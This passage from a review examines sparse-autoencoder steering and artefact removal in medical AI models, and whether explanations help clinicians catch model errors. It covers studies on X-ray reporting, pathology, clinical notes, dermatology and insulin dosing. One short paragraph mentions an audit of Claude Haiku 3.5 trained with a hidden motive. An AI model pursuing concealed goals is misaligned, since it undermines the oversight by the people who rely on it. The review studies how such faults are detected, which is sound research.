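Bouzid and colleagues report the strength of the intervention, pairs of outputs and overall frequencies. They don't report a comparison with random directions or a check by radiologists, so the 27.4% figure depends on GPT-4o's reading of the reports.

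### Choosing features by their effects

One way around unreliable labels is to choose features without them. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, did this in May 2026 for three models that write chest X-ray reports: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. In each of four layers, they took about 500 features whose activity differed between good and bad reports. They ablated each feature in turn while the model wrote 100 reports, and measured the effect on each type of error:

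Δ = average of (errors with the feature ablated − errors without ablation)

If Δ is negative, the feature was contributing to errors of that type, so the researchers suppress it. If Δ is positive, the feature was helping prevent those errors, so they boost it. A program called GREEN counts the errors, using a language model to compare each report with the radiologist's.

For the final reports, they changed dozens of features per layer at once:

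h′ = h + α × (sum of cd over boosted features − sum of cd over suppressed features)

Setting α = 1 would double every boosted feature and remove every suppressed one. For RadVLM, the best α was 0.2, which strengthened or weakened each feature by only a fifth. This is much gentler than adding 10 units to a feature that may not be active.

#### What the features respond to and what they do

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also looked at the text that activated some of these features, which was a poor guide to the features' effects. One feature responded most strongly to sentences that report an effusion together with atelectasis. Ablating it made the model report more false findings and miss slightly fewer real ones, though one might expect it to miss more. Ablating another feature made the model miss 0.37 more findings per report but put 0.08 fewer in the wrong place.

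Some of the measured effects may be fragile. One feature was active when the model got stuck repeating that there is a prosthetic aortic valve. Ablating it added 0.30 false findings per report, so the researchers think the feature helps stop this repetition. But that is only 30 false findings across the 100 test reports, and the feature was strongly active in just 43 of 9,951 reports. A single report that kept repeating itself could account for most of the 30.

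#### A better score with more errors

The GREEN score rose for all three models, from 27.7 to 28.8 out of 100 for RadVLM, from 28.5 to 31.4 for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3 to 24.9 for CheXOne. A hospital that saw only these figures would conclude that steering reduces errors. For RadVLM, on 3,314 test reports, the total went up:

| Type of error | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
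| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| Comparison with an earlier X-ray | 265 | 202 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The score can rise along with the errors because of how GREEN calculates it:

GREEN = M / (M + E)

The score is M / (M + E), where M is the number of findings that match the radiologist's report and E is the number of errors. A report with two matches and four errors scores 2/6 = 0.33. If steering turns one missing finding into a match and adds two false findings, the report has three matches and five errors, and its score rises to 3/8 = 0.38. Recovering a missing finding both adds a match and removes an error.

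Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say the steered reports are more complete but repeat some stock phrases, and argue that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than an unnecessary remark. That view is reasonable, but it depends on what the 1,112 additional false findings are. In one published case from another collection, the original report correctly described a normal chest with a catheter, and the steered report added an effusion and atelectasis. No radiologist reviewed the false findings to determine how many were similar.

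RadVLM did better on that other collection, IU-Xray. With the same features and settings, missing findings fell by 850, false findings rose by 223 and total errors fell by 713. The method therefore also works on X-rays from another source, but its balance of benefits and harms varies. The features to boost had similar effects in all three models, but the features to suppress differed considerably, so researchers would have to repeat at least the search for features to suppress for each new model.

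### Removing artefacts

Other researchers remove features that they think a model shouldn't use, such as traces of the scanner or of the way a hospital formats its notes. In the published studies, a program rather than a person usually selected these features.

#### Scanner effects in pathology

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 3,840 features on a pathology network's activations, using images of the same prostate tissue from two scanners, about 8,000 from each. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from these features. They set the features that most strongly indicated the second scanner to zero, and trained another classifier on the remaining features to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

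Scanning the same tissue on both scanners is a good design because the patient's biology can't explain a difference between the two images. But the removed features could still contain biological information. A feature for dark nuclei, for example, might be stronger on one scanner and also help predict a relapse. Many of the scanner features responded to similar tissue on both scanners, although some also responded to the empty background.

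The gains were small. On images from the two scanners, the average AUC was 0.684 with the original network, 0.693 with the SAE and 0.696 after the researchers also removed 256 features, so most of the improvement came from using the SAE. On four sets of images prepared or scanned differently, removing 256 features left the average slightly below that of the original network. The average rose from 0.614 to 0.622 only when the researchers removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features, and the AUC on one of the four sets still fell from 0.605 to 0.586.

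Removing 91% of the features is hard to describe to a pathologist as removing scanner effects. Which features were removed did matter, because removing those that indicated the first scanner did not consistently help, and removing many of them did harm. Witte and colleagues suggest narrowing the ranking to a small set of features that pathologists could evaluate, but leave this to future work.

#### Technical effects in single-cell models

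*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes a similar intervention on models of gene activity. Sparse autoencoders trained on scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer learned both biological and technical features. Editing features reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the core biological signal.

This is consistent with Kendiukhov's finding that Geneformer has learned little about which genes control which others. An intervention can reduce a technical effect by using a feature that tracks how a laboratory handled its cells, even if the model doesn't represent the cause and effect needed to predict what happens when someone switches off a gene. A biologist checking such an intervention would mainly want to know whether the laboratories had also studied different patients. If one laboratory supplied most of the tumour samples, removing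 its "technical" features could also remove information about the disease.

#### Formatting in clinical notes

In August 2026, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, built the intervention into training. Their method, CAST, predicts from an intensive care patient's discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google language model, labelled each SAE feature three times from its ten strongest examples. CAST removes a feature only if all three runs called it an artefact of formatting or de-identification and unrelated to mortality:

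h′ = h − (sum of cd over all artefact features)

The later layers then train on the edited activations, so the model learns not to rely on the artefacts. This is an advantage over ablating features after training, when the model may still depend on them.

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary training in eight main settings. AUC improved significantly in four. F1 improved significantly in five at the standard threshold for predicting death, but in none when each model used its own best threshold, so part of the apparent gain comes from the choice of threshold. The clearest benefit was in the predicted probabilities, which matched the observed death rates better in seven of the eight settings.

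The language model was at least partly right about which features were artefacts. Removing them improved the predictions, while removing the same number of features that it had linked to mortality made the predictions worse. But no clinician reviewed the list, and some entries look doubtful. One removed feature responds to ticked boxes such as "(x) yes". In the published example, the tick is formatting but also records the answer to a question about whether certain services had been considered.

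CAST also produces an audit trail, which estimates how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction. On 30 notes, ranking features by these estimates gave almost the same order as ranking them by the measured effect of removing them (a correlation of 0.98), although the estimated sizes were less accurate. The ranking therefore seems fairly faithful, but the labels seem less reliable. In the paper's main summary, one feature that pushes predictions towards death is labelled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. An appendix describes the same feature as any worsening or new symptom, and its example text reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain". Many clinicians would recognise this as standard advice to patients on when to call a doctor. If so, the feature responds to the kind of boilerplate that CAST is supposed to remove, and its label wrongly suggests that it is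 clinically relevant.

The feature in the appendix that most strongly pushes the model towards predicting death responds to a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, even though that is a healthy finding. The main summary omits this feature. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians need to validate the labels and review the removed features.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

A hospital that wants to change a model's behaviour could also reword the prompt, clean up the input or train the model further. Steering has to compete with these methods, which experts can usually understand more easily.

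In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons between changing a model's internals and changing its input. They found that MedGemma 4B's answers to questions about X-rays could depend on the wording. One SAE feature activated strongly on formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" (312) and weakly on casual ones such as "Big heart?" (23). The word "evidence" gave 342 in a formal question and 68 in a casual one, so the feature wasn't simply responding to particular words. They clamped this feature to zero and compared the result with putting every question into a fixed template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

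| | Questions where rewording changed the answer | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% |
| Feature clamped to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% |

The template achieved two thirds of the improvement with about half the loss in accuracy, and any radiologist can read it and understand what it does. Clamping, however, reduced the number of changed answers further and made the model depend slightly more on the image. Clamping random features, a control that the MAIRA-2 study lacks, had no effect. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the intervention also cut the share of questions with changed answers, from 42.4% to 33.8%.

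Mu and Chen compared CAST with a simpler alternative, deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training. With one of the two language models, deletion gave an AUC of 0.855, close to the 0.858 of the best version of CAST. With the other, its AUC was lower than CAST's. GPT-4, which had no training on the task, reached an F1 of 0.324, about the same as the best version of CAST (0.323).

Outside medicine, the main evidence comes from AxBench, a test of how well different methods make a model write about a given topic. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and concluded that even simple baselines did better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was mainly because of how the features had been chosen and labelled. They matched features to topics using posts tagged by hand, kept only features that measurably influenced the model's output, and set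 the steering strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute. Prompting the model to write about the topic still worked better.

This is also the closest thing to a test in chemistry or law, since some of the posts came from online forums on those subjects. But GPT-4o graded the results on fluency, following the instruction and including the topic, so a text about limitation periods could get full marks even if it gave the wrong deadline.

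Steering works better than it did in the MAIRA-2 study, particularly when researchers choose features by their measured effects and make gentler changes. It can also take little computing time. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues needed about 27 hours of processor time to steer RadVLM, compared with roughly 350 for reinforcement learning. They don't present steering as a replacement for further training, and they leave comparisons with other lightweight methods to future work. For a hospital that only wants better output, a clear prompt or a cleaner input is still the sensible first step.

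The case for interventions is stronger when the goal is to find out what a model uses, which a prompt can't show. Sadanandan and Behzadan took 158 cases in which rewording had changed MedGemma's answer, and removed the change that the rewording had caused in the formality feature. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and in 23 cases the original answer came back. A radiologist can conclude that formal wording affects the model partly through this feature. In the other 135 cases the answer stayed changed, so something else in the model must also respond to the wording.

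## Whether explanations help experts catch a model's errors

An accurate account of what a model uses does little for patients unless it changes what doctors do, especially when the model is wrong. Researchers who test explanations on doctors measure three outcomes, which studies often mix:

- how confident the doctors are, in themselves or in the model
- how often they decide correctly when the model is right
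- how often they decide correctly when the model is wrong

An explanation can make doctors more confident, and more accurate when the model is right, yet worse at noticing when it is wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 patients:

| | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (90 patients) | 78 | 87 |
| Model wrong (10 patients) | 5 | 1 |
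| All 100 patients | 83 | 88 |

With explanations, accuracy rises by five points, but the doctors catch only one of the model's ten errors, down from five. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the explanations worked.

To test whether explanations help experts catch a model's errors, a study needs cases in which the researchers know that the model is wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment in which all the diagnostic advice was correct. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labelled as AI-generated and came with a mark on the X-ray. But when all the advice is right, anything that makes physicians follow it more often will improve their results, including misplaced trust. Good models make few mistakes, so researchers usually have to add some, but participants who see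 many errors may become more watchful than they would be at work.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers can ask for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. Two percentages then describe what happened when the expert and the model disagreed:

relative AI reliance = (wrong answers that the expert corrects after right advice) / (cases where the expert starts out wrong and the model is right)

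relative self-reliance = (right answers that the expert keeps despite wrong advice) / (cases where the expert starts out right and the model is wrong)

Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used these measures with 223 dermatologists, who each classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant. Relative AI reliance was only 10% (139 of 1,384 cases), while relative self-reliance was 86% (487 of 569). So the advice led the dermatologists to correct 139 mistakes and make 82 new ones. The net gain was 57 correct decisions out of about 5,350, which matches the paper's reported average improvement of 1%.

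The dermatologists in this study saw no explanations. They passed up 1,245 chances to correct a mistake and were misled only 82 times, so an explanation that only made them trust the AI more would probably raise their accuracy. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, describes a similar pattern. AI advice raised accuracy by two percentage points, appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

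Neither percentage counts cases in which the expert and the model make the same mistake. An explanation that exposed the model's error would arguably be most valuable in those cases, because nothing else prompts the expert to reconsider. Both percentages also require the expert to make a first decision without AI. When a trial shows the advice from the start, the best available measure is the expert's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong.

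### When the model is wrong

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, run in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

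Clinicians were 73.0% accurate on the two cases they assessed without AI. Another six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with image-based explanations (226 people). The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

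| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points (the figures in the table are rounded), with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Because the interval includes zero, the trial does not establish whether explanations helped. The data are compatible with a small harm, but also with a benefit of five or six points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

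The trial makes it very unlikely that explanations removed the damage done by the biased model. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would make up for less than two thirds of an 11.3-point loss. The interval for the loss that remained with explanations runs from 4.9 to 13.2 points, well above zero. A hospital would be wrong to rely on such explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment that found a sharper contrast between right and wrong advice. Radiologists and other physicians received either local explanations, which concern the case at hand, or global ones, which concern how the model works in general. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time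 with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. That 2.5-point difference may be due to chance, but with either kind of explanation, physicians were wrong in about three quarters of these cases.

These figures also show how misleading an average can be. If the model is right in a share p of cases, switching from global to local explanations changes average accuracy by

7.5p − 2.5(1 − p)

percentage points. This is positive whenever p is above 0.25. Local explanations would therefore look like an improvement with almost any model good enough to use, even though they did nothing to help physicians catch its errors. One of the researchers noted that physicians with local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly whether or not it was right.

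Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained wrong advice. Only 13 of the 45 studies, a partly different group from the 13 above, reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

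A larger review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, also found mixed results. Of 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Most of the 57 studies that measured trust did so by asking participants, which is weak evidence of whether they trusted the model in the right cases.

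### Gains from following the model more often

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested explanations in dermatologists' own terms. Each of 76 dermatologists examined 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. In the first phase they saw the classifier's diagnosis. In the second they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named a visible characteristic that doctors use to recognise melanoma and marked where it was. The measure was balanced accuracy:

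(share of melanomas recognised + share of moles recognised) / 2

The dermatologists' average score rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. With eight images of each kind, one more correct answer raises a dermatologist's score by 6.25 points, so the average gain is slightly less than half a correct answer per person.

Even that may not be due entirely to the explanations. The phase with explanations always came second, so the dermatologists had already seen every lesion once. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the evidence for this comes from radiology. Randomising the order of the phases would have shown whether the second look made a difference.

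It is also unclear whether the dermatologists became better at judging the classifier or only followed it more. In the 753 cases used to analyse eye movements, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its full test set, higher than the dermatologists reached with its help. Agreeing with it more often would therefore raise their scores even if they caught none of its errors. The overall figure of 82.7% doesn't show which happened, because it combines cases where the classifier was right with cases where it was wrong.

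When doctors ignore too much of a model's good advice, following the model more often is still an improvement. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Everyone reviewed all the scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

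The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the advice was right for 80% of scans and wrong for 20%. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). That would raise an accuracy of 80% to about 88%. This increase combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, and it excludes the scans on which the advice was wrong.

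Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm overall than accepting incorrect advice. This comparison depends heavily on how often the advice was incorrect, which was the case for 10 of the 50 scans. If participants rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the incorrect advice, they would make four mistakes by rejecting advice and three by accepting it, even though incorrect advice would be three times as likely to lead to a mistake. At the same rates, a biased model that is wrong half the time would lead to more mistakes from accepting advice than from rejecting it.

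### More confidence, with or without accuracy

In a study of insulin doses, clinicians' confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had eight clinicians choose doses for 40 hospital patients. They chose first on their own, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and a list of the factors that had raised or lowered it. Three specialists supplied the reference doses.

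| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the error compared with the recommended dose alone, and practice may have affected the results because the order was fixed. Most of the improvement came from junior clinicians, while both junior and senior clinicians became more confident.

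There is a further reason for caution about this added confidence. He and colleagues used an extended form of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors behind it, and adjusted them to agree with medical knowledge. In simplified form, their software looks for the explanation α that minimises

(mismatch between α and the model's behaviour) + Σₖ λₖ × (extent to which α breaks medical rule k)

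A panel of specialists helped write the rules. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch then rose. The unadjusted explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. After He and colleagues added the rule, the explanation showed the combination raising the dose.

They describe this as correcting an error in the explanation, and it may be, because such estimates are noisy. But the model may really have responded to the rise in blood sugar in the wrong direction. In that case, the original explanation was faithful, and the rule hid a dangerous fault from the people best placed to notice it. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items fully correct after the adjustments, up from 52.5% before, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness to the model.

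#### Secretly faulty explanations

He and colleagues also tested whether clinicians would accept any explanation they were given. For ten cases, they randomly reassigned the contributions among the factors without telling the clinicians. Experts checked that none of the resulting explanations happened to be medically plausible. The benefit from the AI shrank and sometimes turned into harm, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable.

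This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations, since people who ignored them should have done equally well with nonsense. It is weaker evidence about whether explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors, because the recommended dose was still the model's real one. A clinician who noticed the nonsense could reasonably have moved away from a good dose and lost accuracy. The benefit score also combined accuracy with confidence, so a justified loss of confidence could lower it. A test of error-catching would need to pair wrong doses with faithful explanations.

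#### Four ways of presenting the same reasons

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI. They varied whether the AI presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and they had it make more mistakes in half of the blocks.

| Format | Accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) | Time per case (seconds) |
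|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 4.05 | 93 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 3.53 | 106 |
| Table | 96.8% | 3.02 | 88 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 4.17 | 92 |

Format had a significant effect on trust and time but not on accuracy. Participants trusted highlighted text far more than tables, although they were slightly less accurate with it, so their trust clearly did not reflect their performance. The study is weak evidence that format never matters for accuracy. Each format covered 220 diagnoses, so the best and worst differed by only about four answers, and 97% accuracy left little room for improvement. The study also had no condition without explanations.

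The less reliable AI lowered accuracy only from 97.5% to 95.5%. The doctors evidently caught most of its mistakes without needing an explanation, probably because they had studied each case for up to 90 seconds before seeing the advice and had only three diagnoses to choose from.

#### Experience

In several studies, explanations affected less experienced clinicians more. Junior doctors in the insulin study improved most with real explanations and were hurt most by faulty ones, and novices in the brain-scan trial found annotations especially useful. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) also reports, from research on skin disease, that the benefits and risks depend on the user's expertise. But Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between experience and improvement. The subtitle of Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' *The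 human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, which refers to "clinician variability in trust, reliance, and performance", suggests that individual differences may matter as much as seniority.

### Whether the answer becomes cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of these mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. The explanation does not have to describe accurately how the AI reached that answer, and an accurate description is of little use for deciding a particular case if it does not help with verification.

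In their main example, an AI says whether there is a way through a maze and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. Suppose a person takes 60 seconds to solve a maze and 5 seconds to check a path, and the AI draws a valid path for 80 of 100 solvable mazes. Without the paths, the person can either trust the AI and accept its errors or spend 6,000 seconds solving every maze. With the paths, checking all 100 takes 500 seconds and solving the other 20 takes 1,200. The person gets every maze right in less than a third of the time, without knowing anything about how the AI works.

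Fok and Weld compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. They contrast it with the usual explanations in AI research, which list how much each factor contributed to a prediction. Such a list might reveal that the AI used an absurd factor. More often, it matches what the person already thinks and reassures them, or it differs slightly and they explain the difference away.

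To support the theory, they sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation made verification possible and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This is called complementary performance:

accuracy of the team > the higher of (accuracy of the person, accuracy of the AI)

In five of the 29 experiments, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. All five achieved complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 experiments achieved this, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

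The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the results were known. The five successes also come from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, which differ from most of what doctors do. And the theory risks becoming circular if people decide that an explanation "enabled verification" because it worked. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how quickly and accurately experts can tell right answers from wrong ones with the explanation before running the trial.

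#### Testing the theory on the medical trials

The brain-scan trial fits the theory well. A mark on a CT scan shows a radiologist where to look, and she can often see for herself whether there is blood, which takes less effort than searching the whole scan. But if the AI detects no bleeding, it has nothing to mark, and she still has to search everything. Annotations should therefore help most on scans with bleeding, which is what Gaube and colleagues found. Correct advice with annotations did not significantly reduce reading time compared with no AI, perhaps because participants spent time checking the marks.

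Pneumonia is harder to verify from a mark on an image. A cloudy patch on an X-ray might be pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, and a doctor has to combine it with the patient's fever, blood tests and history. An image-based explanation does not combine this evidence, so the randomised trial unsurprisingly found no clear protection against biased predictions. The insulin explanations have the same limitation, because a clinician cannot tell from a list of factors that raised the dose whether 8 units is better than 6.

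The dermatologists' terms fall in between. A dermatologist can quickly check whether a lesion has the characteristic that the classifier names, and dermatologists define suspicious lesions partly by such characteristics. But some harmless moles have them too, so finding one does not confirm the diagnosis. A small gain is therefore about what the theory would predict.

The format of a language model's explanation may also affect whether experts catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how such explanations affect physicians' diagnoses in radiology. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of their results, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A list gives physicians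 little to check because it has no steps of reasoning to compare with the image.

The comparison of local and global explanations fits the theory less well. If a mark on an image helps physicians check the model's advice, it should make wrong answers easier to reject as well as right answers easier to accept. Yet physicians given local explanations did better than those given global ones only when the advice was right. The same pattern would appear if the explanations only persuaded physicians to accept the advice, so a gain on correct advice doesn't by itself show that they checked it. To find out whether they did, researchers have to look at the cases where the model was wrong.

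All the trials above recruited medical staff. Fok and Weld's list does include legal decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial, and explanations that ranked the factors did not produce complementary performance there. Their theory implies that lawyers would benefit more from an explanation that cites a particular paragraph of a judgment, because they can check whether the paragraph supports the advice. A chemist who sees which substructure made a model predict toxicity still needs a laboratory test to verify the prediction, though the explanation might help her choose a cheaper test. These are predictions that only trials with lawyers and chemists could confirm.

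### Finding a planted shortcut

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases. They accept that faithful explanations may help people audit a model, which means finding out whether it has learned something it should not use. To test this, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether people find it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three kinds of shortcut in image classifiers: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, so that a model for estimating the age of bones could recognise this group without looking at the bones. They then checked that the model had taken the bait:

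shortcut score = share of images from other predicted classes that switch to class j when the shortcut is added

Here j is the class that the shortcut accompanied in training. If the model classifies 100 X-rays as showing older patients, and adding the tag makes it assign 90 of them to the youngest group, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1. Because they had introduced the fault, they knew what a correct explanation should reveal.

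The researchers tested attribution maps, TCAV (which measures how a concept's direction in the activations affects the prediction) and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Maps and TCAV could reveal a visible shortcut, such as the tag, if the researchers already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blurred background. Maps also made normal models appear to rely on a shortcut when they did not.

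The methods did not reliably expose a shortcut that the user did not know about. One test compared explanations from faulty and normal models for images without the shortcut. This represents an engineer who has no reason to look for X-rays with a tag. A map can only mark what is in the image, so if the tag is absent, the map cannot show that the model would respond to it.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions. The researchers also warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the fault. Among those who were warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

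This is discouraging for anyone who hopes explanations will reveal unsuspected faults, but experts still have an important role. TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of, and a radiologist is far more likely than an engineer to think of a portable scanner or a chest drain. The dermatologists who compared pairs of altered images also named differences, such as the colour balance, without being warned about them. The dog-breed study cannot show how well medical experts would do, because its participants are a poor substitute for physicians.

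The test of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, described earlier, is a more recent planted-fault study with a more encouraging result. A verbalizer helped an AI agent find a motive that nobody had told it about. But the investigator was again not a human expert, and it failed most of the time.

### Explanations of predictions and of internals

The trials with medical staff tested explanations of predictions, so they provide little evidence about the explanations of features and interventions in earlier sections. Participants saw marks on scans, lists of influential factors or reasons in words. None of these required anyone to identify what a direction in the model's activations represents. In the X-ray experiment where all the advice was correct, the researchers labelled the advice given to physicians as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. The annotations could evidently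 be useful without describing any model's computation.

The melanoma study is the most similar to concept-bank methods. Its classifier learned to predict dermatologists' terms from the same internal representation it used for the diagnosis. But unlike a concept bottleneck model, it had separate outputs for the terms and the diagnosis, so it could report an irregular pigment network and still base a melanoma diagnosis on other features. The study therefore shows how dermatologists respond to explanations in their own vocabulary, but not whether they benefit from knowing what the classifier based its diagnosis on.

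Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype-based model that estimates a fetus's age by comparing its image with examples learned in training. Showing those comparisons comes closer to explaining the model's internals because they are part of its computation. TCAV uses a model's activations directly, but its users in the planted-fault study were not medical experts. The five medical experts who predicted activations from feature labels worked with internals, but their task did not include catching an error.

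Explanations of a model's internals might do better than the explanations in these trials. An active feature labelled "portable scanner" could alert a radiologist to a fault that she would miss on an attribution map, which only marks a corner of the image. But such explanations might also do worse, because the label could be wrong and she would have no easy way to check it.

A trial could combine the two designs to test whether explanations help radiologists catch a model's errors. Researchers could train a chest X-ray model to rely on the marker that appears on images from portable scanners, then give one group of radiologists only its predictions, a second group attribution maps and a third group labelled features. They would count how many in each group found the shortcut without a hint. The trial would also need models without a shortcut, because radiologists who suspected every model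 would catch the faulty ones but also reject the good ones.
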